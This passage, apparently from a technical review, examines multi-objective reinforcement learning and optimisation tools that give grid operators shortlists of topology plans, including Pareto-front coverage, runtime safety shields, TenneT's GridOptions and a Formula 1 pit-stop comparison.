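An operator might need at least 8 on the first objective and, once that is met, want as much as possible of the second. An operator who wants to keep every line below 100% and then switch as little as possible has this kind of preference. Among A, B and C, only A meets the requirement, and it scores 2 on the second objective. D also meets it and would have scored 5, but it isn't in the set. The operator makes the right choice from the set without knowing that a better policy was available.

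Using A on a randomly chosen one day in three and C on the other days gives an average of (8, 5.33), which beats D. Hayes and colleagues state the general result that, if policies may act at random, a convex coverage set is enough to construct an equivalent for every policy on the Pareto front. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the mixture never needs more deterministic policies than there are objectives, at least for the long-run averages it studies.

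But whatever its average, C delivers 7 on two days out of three, when the operator in the example needed 8. Hayes and colleagues distinguish users who care about the average over many runs, like a commuter whose boss doesn't mind an occasional late start, from users who care about each run, like a commuter who is fined for every late start. Averaging makes sense for wear on a switch, which builds up over months, but not for line loading, because a light load on Wednesday doesn't undo an overload on Tuesday. Hayes and colleagues also reject random policies when one possible outcome would be disastrous, such as a policy with a small chance of opening every gate of a dam.

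The difference between the convex coverage set and the Pareto front matters in a control room because software that trains only with weighted sums can leave out the option an operator most needs, even if every training run works perfectly.

### Results on five substations

Lautenbacher and colleagues first tested whether the loop produces a better set of policies than choosing weights at random. The random method was also given the extreme weights, which makes it a reasonable baseline. The clearest difference was in the average distance from each point on a reference front to the nearest policy in the set. This distance averaged 0.84 for the loop's sets and 2.22 for the random sets.

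Nobody knows the true front for this grid, so the team built a reference front from the best results of both methods over five repetitions. The loop supplied more of those points, so the test partly compares the loop with its own results. It's fair to conclude that the loop did better than random weights, but we can't tell from the figures how close either method came to the best possible set.

The results are less clear for *hypervolume*, the size of the region of possible results that a set dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. For A, B and C, with (0, 0) as the reference point, the region has an area of 61. On the real objectives, the loop's sets averaged 44.62 and the random sets 37.35, but the standard deviations were 27.32 and 31.67, so the results overlap heavily.

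Hypervolume would be difficult to use as a guide even without the noise. Adding D to the invented set raises the area from 61 to 64, or 5%, although D is the policy the operator in the example wanted. If the reference point is (3, 2) instead, the area rises from 20 to 23, or 15%, and A and B add nothing to it. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this sensitivity to the reference point and also reports *expected utility*, the average score over many possible weights. Expected utility needs no reference point, but when the scores are weighted sums, adding D does not raise it.

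The loop also halved *sparsity*, a measure of the gaps between neighbouring policies, from 0.22 to 0.11. Lautenbacher and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that the set suits decision support. *LEMUR* (2026) notes that a set that has collapsed to a single policy also gets a low score, which looks good. Two nearly identical policies would score well too, but they would give an operator almost no choice. The loop's hypervolume was no worse than that of random weights, so a collapse is unlikely here.

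The paper's abstract emphasises results from a different test. The team compared multi-objective policies with a policy trained on line loading alone, and measured how long each one kept the grid running during the simulated week. In some tests, an adversary disconnected lines at random.

| Test | Multi-objective policy | Line loading only |
|---|---|---|
| No line failures | 94.83% | 82.66% |
| Up to two failures a day | 97.68% | 58.61% |
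| Up to four failures a day | 90.33% | 66.47% |
| No failures, 75% of the training | 90.44% | 84.95% |
| No failures, 50% of the training | 95.27% | 73.39% |

With up to four failures a day, the multi-objective policy kept the grid running for 6.3 days on average and the other policy for 4.7. Lautenbacher and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra rewards, which train a policy to stay near the default topology and switch rarely. This is plausible because the default topology is fully connected, and a fully connected grid generally copes better when a line fails.

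The comparison is seriously flawed, though, because the multi-objective policy was selected for survival and the line-loading policy was not. For each random starting point, the loop trained several multi-objective policies, and an algorithm then picked the one that survived longest, excluding those trained at extreme weights. If survival varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best of five runs will beat a single run by about 12 points on average, even if the extra rewards are useless. That is as large as the gap without line failures. It would not explain the 39-point gap with up to two failures a day, so the extra rewards may well help. A fairer test would train equally many policies on line loading alone and pick the best of those too.

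The figures are also erratic. The line-loading policy survived longer with up to four failures a day than with up to two. The multi-objective policy did better with half the training than with all of it, and better with some failures than with none. Such reversals are unsurprising with only two test scenarios, but they make it hard to rely much on any single percentage.

No operator chose among the policies. The algorithm selected them by survival time, a single measure that was not one of the three objectives. The test supports the claim that training with rewards for restraint helps a policy keep a small grid running. An engineer might get the same benefit by adding those rewards when training a single policy. The experiment could not show whether operators would benefit from having the whole set. Lautenbacher and colleagues say that a grid of five substations does not reflect the complexity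 of a real one, and that future work should include redispatch and operating costs.

### Plans for TenneT's grid

In *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025) modelled a real grid with 1,659 substations and 1,338 lines, using historical data from TenneT. Their software can choose among roughly 100,000 topologies. They argue that existing multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) methods can't handle a problem this large, because exploring many trade-offs during training multiplies an already large search. So they train one policy with one fixed trade-off and generate a variety of options afterwards.

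The researchers tried two versions of the first phase. One uses PPO and considers each hour separately. Its reward weights low N-1 loading in that hour at 0.15, the number of following hours the same topology would stay within limits at 0.7, and the loading over those hours at 0.15. The 0.7 weight favours topologies that can stay in place for a long time, which reduces switching. The other version uses AlphaZero and considers the whole day. It weights loading at 0.95 and keeping the previous hour's topology at 0.05.

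The second phase is a conventional search. For each hour of the coming day, the software gets a topology from the policy and simulates how it would perform in the later hours. Then, for each possible number of changes from 1 to 24, it tries every combination of switching times and keeps the plan with the lowest N-1 loading at the worst moment of the day. It then removes dominated plans. The number of combinations grows from 276 for two switching times to about 2.7 million for twelve, but the search stays manageable because the simulations are already done, so scoring a plan mostly means looking up numbers.

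The operator would receive a set of day-ahead plans in 4 to 7 minutes, leaving time to review them. The difference from Lautenbacher and colleagues' approach matters for human command because the trained policy never acts on the grid. It suggests topologies, the search schedules them, and the operator can read each plan in full.

El Manyari and colleagues call a day "solved" if at least one plan keeps the N-1 loading below 100%. They trained the software on 50 days, and it solved all 31 test days from the same period. In a later period of 181 days, the PPO version solved 137 days and the AlphaZero version solved 136. Leaving the grid in its reference topology solved 84 of those days, and adding three fixed expert topologies as options raised this to 126.

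The software always includes the reference plan, so it was certain to solve those 84 days. Of the 97 days that needed some action, the PPO version solved 53 and the expert options solved 42. The gain is useful but modest, and the expert options were not a demanding baseline because each kept one topology all day, while a human operator can switch at noon and switch back at eight. The tests also used a simplified calculation of power flows. The paper says its method could save grid companies millions of euros a year, but this is an extrapolation from current congestion costs, since no operator used the plans.

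The method is efficient, but it limits operators' choice because all the plans draw on topologies that one policy proposed under one set of weights. TenneT had listed five objectives, but the plans trade off only two, N-1 loading and the number of changes. An operator who would accept a slightly higher loading in return for fewer open splits may not find such a plan in the set. El Manyari and colleagues suggest training the policy to aim for a specified number of splits, running it for each number and merging the results. They would also like to offer different plans with the same scores, so that operators could choose on grounds the software doesn't measure.

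### One network for every weighting

The outer loop trains a separate network for each set of weights. The alternative is to train one network that takes the weights as input, along with the state of the system. Training uses many different sets of weights, so that the network learns to adjust its behaviour to them. A user can then enter any weights and get a policy immediately. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such methods *preference-conditioned* and contrasts them with methods that learn many separate policies.

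The idea dates from before 2020, and much recent work tries to make it more reliable. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which concerns language models, found that one shared policy produced a front comparable to that of separately trained ones. This is some evidence against the worry that a shared network will be mediocre at everything. *Momba* (2026) modernises the network of an existing preference-conditioned method without changing the learning algorithm, then tests it at 100 evenly spaced sets of weights. An outer loop would need up to 100 training runs to produce as many candidates.

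A single network does not by itself solve the problem of policy D. If it learns from weighted sums, it misses the same policies they miss. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends weighted sums by arguing that, when policies may act at random, every point on the front can be recovered with some set of weights. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, show why this is of limited help. At w = 0.625 in the invented example, A, C and every mixture of them score exactly 7, so training has no reason to return a mixture and in practice tends to return A or C. An operator who moved the weight from 0.62 to 0.63 would see the results jump from (7, 7) to (10, 2).

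Kubo and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a *smooth Tchebycheff* score. It starts from an ideal point I, with a value for each objective that no policy can exceed. It then looks at how far a policy falls short on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and penalises mainly the largest one:

u(V, w) = −τ log Σₖ exp( wₖ(Iₖ − Vₖ) / τ )

The number τ controls the smoothing. As it approaches zero, only the largest weighted shortfall counts. In the example the ideal point is (10, 9). With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the four policies compare as follows:

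| Policy | Shortfalls | Weighted shortfalls | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 2) | 0 and 7 | 0 and 2.33 | 2.33 |
| B (3, 9) | 7 and 0 | 4.67 and 0 | 4.67 |
| C (7, 7) | 3 and 2 | 2 and 0.67 | 2 |
| D (8, 5) | 2 and 4 | 1.33 and 1.33 | 1.33 |

D has the smallest maximum, so the software selects it. If policies may act at random, as in Kubo and colleagues' theory, the same weights lead to a policy between A and C that averages about (8.1, 5.2). In both cases, the software can reach a part of the front that weighted sums skip, though a random policy still falls short on some days.

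For problems with finitely many states and actions, Kubo and colleagues prove that each set of positive weights has exactly one best result, and that every point on the front is best for some weights. They also prove that, away from the extremes, a small change in the weights changes the result only slightly, so the sudden jump from C to A disappears. The proofs do not extend to neural networks, and the team tested those by experiment. On eight benchmark tasks with six competing methods, theirs had an average rank of 1.75 on hypervolume, against 4.25 for a similar network trained on weighted sums. On expected utility, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, a difference within the margin of error.

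Outside small problems, nobody knows the ideal point in advance, so the software has to estimate it during training, as it did in *GraphAllocBench* (2026). *GraphAllocBench* compared several scoring formulas and found smooth Tchebycheff the most robust on fronts with pronounced dents like the one where D sits.

Another method, *PA2D-MORL* (Hu and Luo, 2024), keeps a set of separate, undominated policies. It finds the neighbouring policies that are furthest apart and trains them more to fill the gap. In the invented set, the widest gap is between A and C, where D lies. The method also saves undominated policies that appear partway through training, so it could keep D if training produced it, whereas the outer loop would discard D. Hu and Luo tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks.

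*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents the most ambitious of the 2026 methods, which borrows from language models. One network trains on recordings of simulated robots that balance speed, energy use and similar objectives, first on a large and uneven collection and then on the best recordings only. The team removed 30% of the data to leave gaps in the range of preferences, and tested whether the network could fill them. Compared with the previous best method, it achieved a higher hypervolume in 30 of 36 tests, but the median gain was only about 1%. Sparsity improved by a median of 29%. Together, these results show that the network mostly filled in the front and did little to extend it.

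Yang and colleagues adapted the network to a robot it had not seen, with a little further training, and it did better than a network trained from scratch. They cannot yet say whether it had learned something general about trade-offs or only a lot about how robots move. General knowledge of trade-offs would be much more useful to a grid company, since data on robot movement is unlikely to help it run substations. *Geometric Pareto Control* (2026) addresses power grids and similar systems more directly. It proposes using their known physics and operating limits to map out the trade-offs before deployment, so that the controller can follow changing priorities without retraining.

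A network that accepts any weighting of the priorities would give operators a much finer choice than a list of three policies. It would also be harder to check. Engineers can run each of three policies through a thousand simulated days, but they can test only a sample of the possible weightings, and an operator may choose one that nobody has tested.

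## Checking the candidates and finding the missing ones

Operators can choose badly through no fault of their own, because the candidate they pick may be unsafe or a better one may be missing from the set. Engineers can test each candidate for safety, but these tests won't reveal missing candidates. To find those, engineers need an independent way of working out what the set should contain.

### Checks before the choice

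Software that searches for topologies usually calculates power flows with the *DC approximation*, which ignores losses and differences in voltage level to make the equations linear. A full *AC* calculation includes both but is orders of magnitude slower. Westerbeck and colleagues' tool uses the DC approximation to evaluate tens of thousands of topologies per second, then runs an AC calculation on some of the best ones before operators see them. It can't recheck every promising topology in the 15 minutes available, so it selects a varied sample. A good topology can be missing from the operator's list because there was no time to check it.

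A topology that passes these checks can still be unsafe. Westerbeck and colleagues leave operators to check short-circuit currents and dynamic stability (whether the grid settles down after a sudden disturbance), because calculating them for every candidate would take too long. For the failure of a busbar, the conductor that joins lines inside a substation, the search only requires a new topology to be no worse than the existing one. A topology that would overload nearby lines can therefore pass if the grid already had that weakness.

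*Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) likewise uses the DC approximation to search for topologies and redispatch together, and checks selected solutions with AC calculations. The search also limits the voltage angle difference across an open switch, because topologies found without this limit can fail in an AC calculation.

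Engineers can also repeat the checks with altered forecasts, because a plan with a lower forecast loading may leave less room for error. Suppose candidate C from the grid example has a forecast loading of 96% and gains 1.5 percentage points for every extra 100 megawatts of wind in the north. It reaches its limit when the wind produces about 270 megawatts more than forecast. Another plan has a forecast loading of 98% but gains only 0.5 points per 100 megawatts, so it doesn't reach its limit until the wind produces 400 megawatts more than forecast.

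A longer test can show whether a topology is useful beyond the conditions used to select it. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) selects topologies using 365 points in time, then tries them on a year of data from a test grid. In one case, the best single topology cut generation costs by only 0.056%, and in another there was no apparent saving.

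### Checks while a policy runs

Engineers can simulate every action in a plan in advance, but they can simulate only a sample of the actions a policy might take. A policy that causes an overload on 0.3% of days would do so about once a year on a real grid, yet it would have about a one in twenty chance of getting through a thousand simulated days without one. The simulated days may also differ from the real ones. A policy therefore needs another check each time it proposes an action.

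A *shield* is software that monitors a policy as it runs and overrides actions that would break a safety rule. *Follow the STARs* (2025) traces the idea to older methods for monitoring computer programs and supervising control software. The safety filter for inspection satellites works similarly, changing the requested thrust as little as possible. But a grid switch is either open or closed, so a grid shield often has to replace the whole action.

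Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield on simulated grids. Whenever the policy proposes an action, the shield simulates the grid one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the shield vetoes the action and does nothing instead. (Elsewhere the paper describes a search for the safe action closest to the proposed one, but its implementation notes specify doing nothing.)

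In a stress test on a small grid, Malik disconnected a line and measured how long each controller kept the grid running, up to 200 steps. The figures are averages over 20 runs. One controller had two levels, a policy that proposes topology goals and a layer that checks them and carries them out.

| Controller | Steps survived | Heaviest line load | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
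| RL policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the RL policy's survival time but did not keep the lines within their limits, although Malik describes safety as a rule that the shield enforces regardless of the policy's quality. One likely reason is that the shield checks only one step ahead, so it can approve an action that causes an overload later. Another is that doing nothing can be less safe than the action the shield blocks. If a line is at 120% after a failure and a proposed action would bring it down to 105%, the shield blocks the action because 105% is still too high, and the line stays at 120%.

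The two-level controller did much better, but its shield rarely intervened. Since the stress test did not include the same controller without a shield, we can't tell how much the shield contributed. On a larger grid, every controller, including the RL policy alone, survived all 200 steps, but the shield lowered the two-level controller's heaviest line load from 98% to 87%.

Vetoes also change the policy the operator has chosen. In the stress test, the shield replaced about 15% of the RL policy's actions with no action, so an operator who had selected that policy would have been running a mixture of the two. Engineers need to test that mixture before they offer it.

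Some difficulties would remain even with a better simulation. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, explain that a classical shield blocks every action that has any chance of leading to disaster. This guarantees safety within the shield's model of the system, and the shield never interferes with a policy that is already completely safe. But most actions on a grid carry some tiny risk, so such a shield could block nearly all of them.

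Designers can instead accept a small risk at each step, but these risks add up. A shield that permits any action with at most a 0.1% chance of failure allows a total risk of up to 25% over a day of five-minute steps.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can guarantee a limit on total risk and also leave alone every policy that respects the limit. In the kind of example they use, a system is equally likely to end up in either of two situations, each offering a safe action and a disastrous one, and its designers accept a total risk of 50%. A policy that chooses the disastrous action in only one situation stays within the limit, while a policy that chooses it in both is certain to fail. When a policy proposes the disastrous action in one situation, the shield has no record of what that policy would have done in the other, so it cannot distinguish the acceptable policy from the unacceptable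 one. The designers therefore have to decide which acceptable policies the shield will alter, and an operator needs to know whether the policy on offer is one of them.

Every such guarantee also depends on the shield's model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) warns that one standard way of modelling uncertainty requires assumptions that are nearly impossible to confirm by experiment.

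### Every plan for one day

Safety checks would not have helped the operator who needed policy D, because no choice of weights selects it. This omission is easy to see in an invented example with four policies, but finding one in a real problem requires the complete set of best candidates. Groeneveld and colleagues computed that set for one day on part of the Dutch high-voltage grid.

They score each plan on the four quantities that TenneT wants to keep low: the worst N-1 loading, the *depth* (the largest number of extra splits open at one time), the number of topology changes, and the hours spent away from the normal topology.

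The grid had at least 19,590 available topologies in each of the 24 hours, which makes more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans. To avoid trying them all, the *block algorithm* groups consecutive hours with the same topology into a block. A day contains only 300 possible blocks, from single hours to the whole day, and for each one the software looks for the topology with the lowest peak loading. Here is an invented example with three hours and two topologies of equal depth:

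| Topology | First hour | Second hour | Third hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 97% | 103% |
| Q | 99% | 98% | 96% |

If one block covers all three hours, Q is better, with a peak of 99% against 103% for P. If the topology may change after the second hour, using P for the first block and Q for the second lowers the peak to 97%. The operator can therefore choose between a 99% peak with no topology changes and a 97% peak with one.

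The software can choose the topology for each block separately because the day's worst loading is the highest of the blocks' peaks, and a better topology in one block never makes another block worse. The other three objectives depend only on where the blocks begin and end, which of them use the normal topology, and how many splits the plan may have open. The algorithm goes through every combination of these and fills in the best topology for each block. Groeneveld and colleagues allowed at most five changes and a depth of three, which gives about 3.3 million combinations by their formula.

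The software discarded the dominated plans and had the complete Pareto front in under three minutes. That time excludes the substantial work of first calculating the loading of every available topology in every hour.

On the day studied, the N-1 loading in the normal topology ranged from 100% to 144%. The algorithm found 163,807,652 optimal plans, but many have identical scores, so they represent only 83 distinct trade-offs. The lowest loading was about 80%, with five changes and a depth of three. Some plans stayed below 100% with a depth of only two, and some with only one change. All the plans below 100% kept the grid out of its normal topology for the whole day, because a single hour in the normal topology would have brought the worst loading back to at least 100%.

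### What the evolutionary search missed

Groeneveld and colleagues ran an evolutionary search for the same day. The search starts with a varied population of plans, combines pairs of them by taking some hours from each, replaces the topology in a few randomly chosen hours and keeps the best results. They tried 12 settings, with 15 half-hour runs of each, and pooled the runs. The best setting found 9 of the 83 trade-offs, and no setting found a plan that kept the loading below 100%.

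An operator would most want these plans on such a day. They belong to a group of 14 trade-offs in which the grid never returns to its normal topology. The best setting found none of the 14.

The way the search alters plans partly explains the failure. Replacing the topology for one hour in the middle of a block adds two topology changes, which usually makes the plan worse. To build a plan that keeps one unusual topology for twelve hours, the search would have to pick that topology from thousands of options many times, or inherit a long stretch of it from another plan.

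Without the exact answer, an engineer could easily have missed the problem, because progress largely stopped after about 25 minutes, as it would have if the search had found nearly everything worth finding.

Evolutionary search could still work. A version that replaced whole blocks at a time might do much better, and Groeneveld and colleagues recommend trying gentler mutation. Westerbeck and colleagues' tool uses a different evolutionary method, so it may not have the same weakness.

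The study tested no reinforcement learning (RL) method, so it also doesn't show that RL would miss these plans. A policy trained on many congested days might learn to hold an unusual topology for hours, but it might also fail because, for example, it was trained on a weighted sum of objectives. Engineers could find out by running a policy on the day's forecast and comparing its plan with the 83 trade-offs. Groeneveld and colleagues also suggest using the algorithm's plans as examples to train a much faster policy. That policy would need the same comparison, on days outside its training data.

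Even the exact set is complete only for the problem as the researchers defined it. They studied one day, chosen because it was congested, and used the DC approximation and a single forecast. With an AC calculation or different weather, some of the 83 trade-offs might be unsafe, and other plans might beat them. The researchers also did not compare the algorithm with TenneT's existing tool, GridOptions. That tool screens topologies with fast load-flow calculations and covers only eight substations, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025).

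The four objectives also leave out things operators care about, such as the risk that the grid will be unable to meet demand and the number of switching operations inside substations needed to move from one topology to the next. TenneT wants to keep the number of switching operations low, but the block algorithm would need a redesign to include it. A topology's score would depend on the topologies before and after it, so the software could no longer choose for each block separately. An evolutionary search could include this objective, but its answer would be incomplete. Grid companies may therefore have to choose between that and the block algorithm's complete answer to a less realistic problem.

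### Learned advice in Formula 1

*AI-Assisted Decision Support for Formula 1 Pit-Stop Strategy* (Méndez and Thraves, 2026) does compare RL with an exact optimum. On every lap of a Formula 1 race, a strategist decides whether the driver should stop for new tyres and which of three types to fit. Each stop loses the driver roughly 20 to 30 seconds. Softer tyres are faster but wear out sooner, and in dry races drivers must use at least two types. Méndez and Thraves built a race simulator from public data and used it to train policies with five RL methods for eight circuits.

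The researchers first removed rivals and chance events from the simulator, which lets a conventional optimisation program calculate the best possible strategy. They then measured how many seconds slower each policy was than that strategy. They trained each method five times per circuit.

They then put the policies in full races with 20 drivers and random safety cars, which slow the field and make a stop cheaper. The optimisation program also took part and recalculated its strategy on every lap, but it was no longer exact, because it ignores rivals and cannot anticipate safety cars. In a second version of the full races, the rivals' tyre stops and the safety cars came from the real 2024 races. Each version had 500 simulated races per circuit. The last two columns compare average finishing positions with those of the optimisation program:

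| RL method | Time lost to the optimum, best training run | Time lost, median training run | Full simulation | Replay of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | 0.02 s | 0.90 s | 0.28 places better | 0.10 better |
| Double DQN | 0.07 s | 0.60 s | 0.16 worse | 0.16 worse |
| PPO | 0.46 s | 2.50 s | 0.33 better | 0.49 better |
| A2C | 1.38 s | 2.21 s | 0.18 worse | 0.44 better |
| TRPO | 3.59 s | 6.89 s | 0.66 worse | 0.05 worse |

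Reinforcement learning can come very close to an optimum. Recurrent PPO, a version of PPO with a memory, matched the optimum exactly at seven of the eight circuits in its best runs. The median runs were noticeably worse for every method, so a team that trains a policy only once should expect a larger gap.

The ranking also changed when the races became realistic. Double DQN was among the closest to the optimum in the simple test, but it did worse than the optimisation program in the full races. PPO's best runs ranked only third in the simple test, but PPO did best in both kinds of full race. Comparing methods with an exact optimum can reveal a poor one, such as TRPO, but a good result may not carry over to a harder problem.

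In the replays, PPO finished on average 0.66 places ahead of the drivers' own 2024 strategies. Méndez and Thraves ran those strategies through the simulator too. This makes the comparison fairer, because the simulator placed them 0.94 places higher than the drivers' actual finishes. Unlike real teams, the simulated rivals follow patterns from past races and do not respond strategically to the policy.

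Méndez and Thraves also use the PPO policy to check individual decisions. For each option on a given lap, their software simulates the rest of the race 500 times, with the policy making the later decisions. On lap 7 of the 2024 race in Saudi Arabia, just after a safety car came out, the policy recommended medium tyres for a driver who had started on soft ones. On average, hard tyres would have earned 0.54 fewer championship points than mediums, and staying out 2.23 fewer. A strategist who expected the weather to change could choose the hard tyres without giving up many points. With eight parallel processes, the calculation took about 13 seconds, much less time than a lap takes.

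The researchers then reviewed the teams' real decisions in all eight races. The policy agreed with them on 94% of laps, but this is weak evidence of its quality, because on most of those laps the policy recommended no stop and the team made none. They disagreed on 28 laps, and the simulations found a clear difference on 12. The policy's choice was better on seven of these, by an average of 0.73 points, and the team's was better on the other five, by 0.23 points. On one lap of the Bahrain race, the policy's advice to fit hard tyres was better than the team's decision, but medium tyres would have been better still.

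The simulations can therefore reveal bad advice from the policy, but not reliably, because the same policy makes every later decision in the simulated race, and its mistakes there can distort the comparison. Méndez and Thraves have not yet tested the tool with working strategists.

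## Turning many candidates into a list an operator can use

An operator planning tomorrow's switching has no time to study 83 trade-offs, let alone the millions of plans that achieve them. Software has to cut these down to a short list, and each cut can remove a plan the operator would have wanted. The best-documented example is GridOptions, which TenneT has put into a control room. It uses conventional optimisation to produce plans for a single day, not RL policies. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024) describe its first version in *C2*.

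### From forecast to screen

TenneT built GridOptions for a part of its 110-kilovolt grid where land is cheap and many developers want to connect solar parks. The first version can change the topology of nine substations. It uses the forecasts available the evening before, when operators check whether the next day will be safe and can wait about an hour for results. Its five objectives are a low N-1 loading, a low line load with all equipment working, few topology changes, few open couplers (the switches that join two busbars in a substation), and few switching operations between one topology and the next.

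For every time step of the day, the software first calculates the line loads in every available topology, both with all equipment working and after each possible failure. It uses the fast DC approximation and leaves out topologies with more than three open couplers and those in which a failure would cut off part of the grid.

This produces far too many results to combine into plans, so the software next selects topologies that can stay in place for a long time. The developers call this "Tetris selection". At each time step, the software considers only topologies that keep the grid within its limits and counts how many consecutive steps each one stays usable. It picks the topology that lasts longest. Then it finds the time step with the fewest picks so far, picks the longest-lasting topology available there, and repeats this until every step has enough options. Suppose a day has three hours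 and each hour needs two topologies. Topology Q is usable all day, P only in the first two hours, and R only in the third. The software picks Q, then P, and then R, because the third hour still has only one option.

Under the strict limit, a topology that loads a line to 101% for one hour at midday counts as two shorter-lived ones, although an operator might be happy to keep it all day and use redispatch for that hour. Westerbeck and colleagues therefore treat line limits as soft in their tool.

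GridOptions then joins the remaining topologies into plans. It builds a network in which each point is one topology at one time step. Each link to the next time step has a score, a weighted sum of line loads, switching and the other quantities. A plan is a path from the start of the day to the end, and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the one with the lowest total score.

For example, P might have loadings of 95% and 97% in the first two hours, and Q loadings of 99%, 98% and 96% over all three. With a penalty of one point per percentage point of loading, staying in Q totals 293 points. Starting in P and changing to Q for the third hour totals 288, plus a penalty for the change. If that penalty is two points, changing is better, with a total of 290. If it is eight, the total is 296 and staying in Q is better.

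The software draws many sets of weights at random and keeps several of the best-scoring plans for each set. It also adds every plan that keeps one usable topology all day. The method is easy to build, but Viebahn and colleagues admit that it is guaranteed to find the best plans only if the number of draws grows without limit, and they intended to replace it with a more sophisticated one.

Weighted sums can also miss useful candidates, as they missed the policy with results (8, 5) in the earlier training example. Keeping several plans per set of weights partly makes up for this. At a weight of 0.625, that policy would have come third, just behind the two that tied for first. But the runners-up in a search for plans are often near copies of the winner, such as one with the same switch an hour later, and they can take places that could have gone to more distinctive plans. Weighted sums also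 add up costs over the day, so the plan with the lowest total can include one heavily loaded hour that a search for the lowest peak would have avoided.

After a further selection, the software runs full AC calculations on the remaining plans, using the same commercial simulator as TenneT's operators. A table shows four figures for each plan at each time step: the heaviest load with everything working, the N-1 loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Values above the warning thresholds are marked in yellow and red.

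The default plan keeps all couplers closed all day, which operators prefer whenever it is feasible. Operators can sort and filter the other plans, look up the line loads after each possible failure in a given hour, and open a drawing of each substation in the style of their usual control system. In one published example, the default plan has overloads in the N-1 calculation for several hours. Another plan switches two substations in the morning and removes the overloads in all but one time step.

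### Plans that differ in what they do

GridOptions selects the plans to show the operator before the AC calculations. It first clusters plans that use the same topologies, even if they switch between them at different times. Then it groups the clusters by the substations they affect. From each group, it takes the best plan on each of the five objectives, the best plan on average, and a few plans with the fewest switching times. There are usually four or five groups, so this gives about 20 to 30 plans for a day.

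This is a form of *quality-diversity* optimisation, which looks for candidates that score well and also differ in what they do. Choosing by score alone can fill the list with plans that all depend on one substation. For example, two plans that split the same substation, one at noon and the other at one o'clock, can both be on the Pareto front, but the operator can use neither if a maintenance crew is working there.

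A plan with worse scores can be the more useful one. In the first grid example, candidate D needed four topology changes to reach the 104% loading that B reached with two. But if a crew is working tomorrow at the substation that B splits, and D does not touch that substation, D is the better plan. A method that keeps only the Pareto front would have discarded D, while grouping candidates by substation could have kept it as the best of its group.

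The tool by Westerbeck and colleagues uses an algorithm called MapElites to build variety into the search itself. The algorithm sorts topologies into 552 cells according to how many lines or transformers they disconnect (up to two), how many substations they split (up to three) and how many connections they move within substations (up to 45). It compares each topology only with others in the same cell, so a drastic remedy can't displace a mild one.

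Here are the best results for one congested moment on one of the two grids they studied. The figures are overloads in megawatts after full AC calculations, added up over all lines, with each line counted at its worst failure:

| Substations split | Nothing disconnected | One disconnection | Two disconnections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,637 (the grid as it was) | 1,416 | 918 |
| 1 | 2,171 | 1,351 | 909 |
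| 2 | 2,182 | 1,417 | 905 |
| 3 | 1,730 | 1,457 | 908 |

The topology with the lowest overload, 905 megawatts, requires two disconnections and two splits. Two disconnections alone leave an overload of 918 megawatts. Westerbeck and colleagues write that the difference barely exceeds typical forecast errors and that operators would probably prefer the simpler topology. A search that returned only the top result would have given operators only the option with twice as much switching, for a further reduction of 13 megawatts.

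On the other grid, the overload began at 1,269 megawatts, and seven different combinations of splits and disconnections each reduced it to between 160 and 163 megawatts, so operators could hardly choose between them by score. According to Westerbeck and colleagues, the decision then depends on things like the operators' workload and how easily they can carry out each change. No single split or disconnection helped, so an operator who tried remedies one at a time could have concluded that switching was useless.

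The MapElites cells record how much a topology changes, but not where. Two topologies that split different substations can fall in the same cell, which keeps only one, and the discarded one may be the one that avoids the maintenance crew. GridOptions groups topologies by location, so it would put them in separate groups. The designers' definition of a difference should therefore reflect operators' reasons for rejecting plans.

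To learn those reasons, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026, *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*) showed operators topologies and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into constraints for the software. Removing plans that no operator would accept early on makes room on the list for others.

A varied list can still lose most of its options in a full simulation. Westerbeck and colleagues checked topologies from the fast search on the grid in the table, and only 16.9% passed. At that rate, a list of 30 would shrink to five. About a quarter failed because the AC calculation showed that they didn't reduce the overload or that they increased the number of overloaded lines. For many others, the AC calculation found no solution, possibly because the voltage would have collapsed. GridOptions works on a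 different grid and selects its plans differently, so its pass rate may be much better, but a designer who wants operators to have 20 usable options should start with many more.

### Why the first list stayed fixed

According to Viebahn and colleagues, relatively simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. A line at 118% would drop to between 94% and 106%, so some overloads would disappear and others would still need redispatch. They also report a significant improvement over the plans that operators often consider. But they developed the tool themselves, and they do not say how many days they looked at or how much the results varied, leaving the detailed analysis for a separate article. These early figures are encouraging, but they do not establish how much GridOptions saves.

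Producing a new set of plans every day could keep operators waiting too long for the full calculation. It could also overload them, because they must understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they use it on a real grid. At five minutes each, 25 plans would take more than two hours.

The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist. Developers run the search on a large set of past days, discuss promising plans with the operators and update the list about once a month. Each day, the software simulates only the plans on the list with the new forecast and shows how they would perform. The operator still chooses among several plans, but has seen all of them before.

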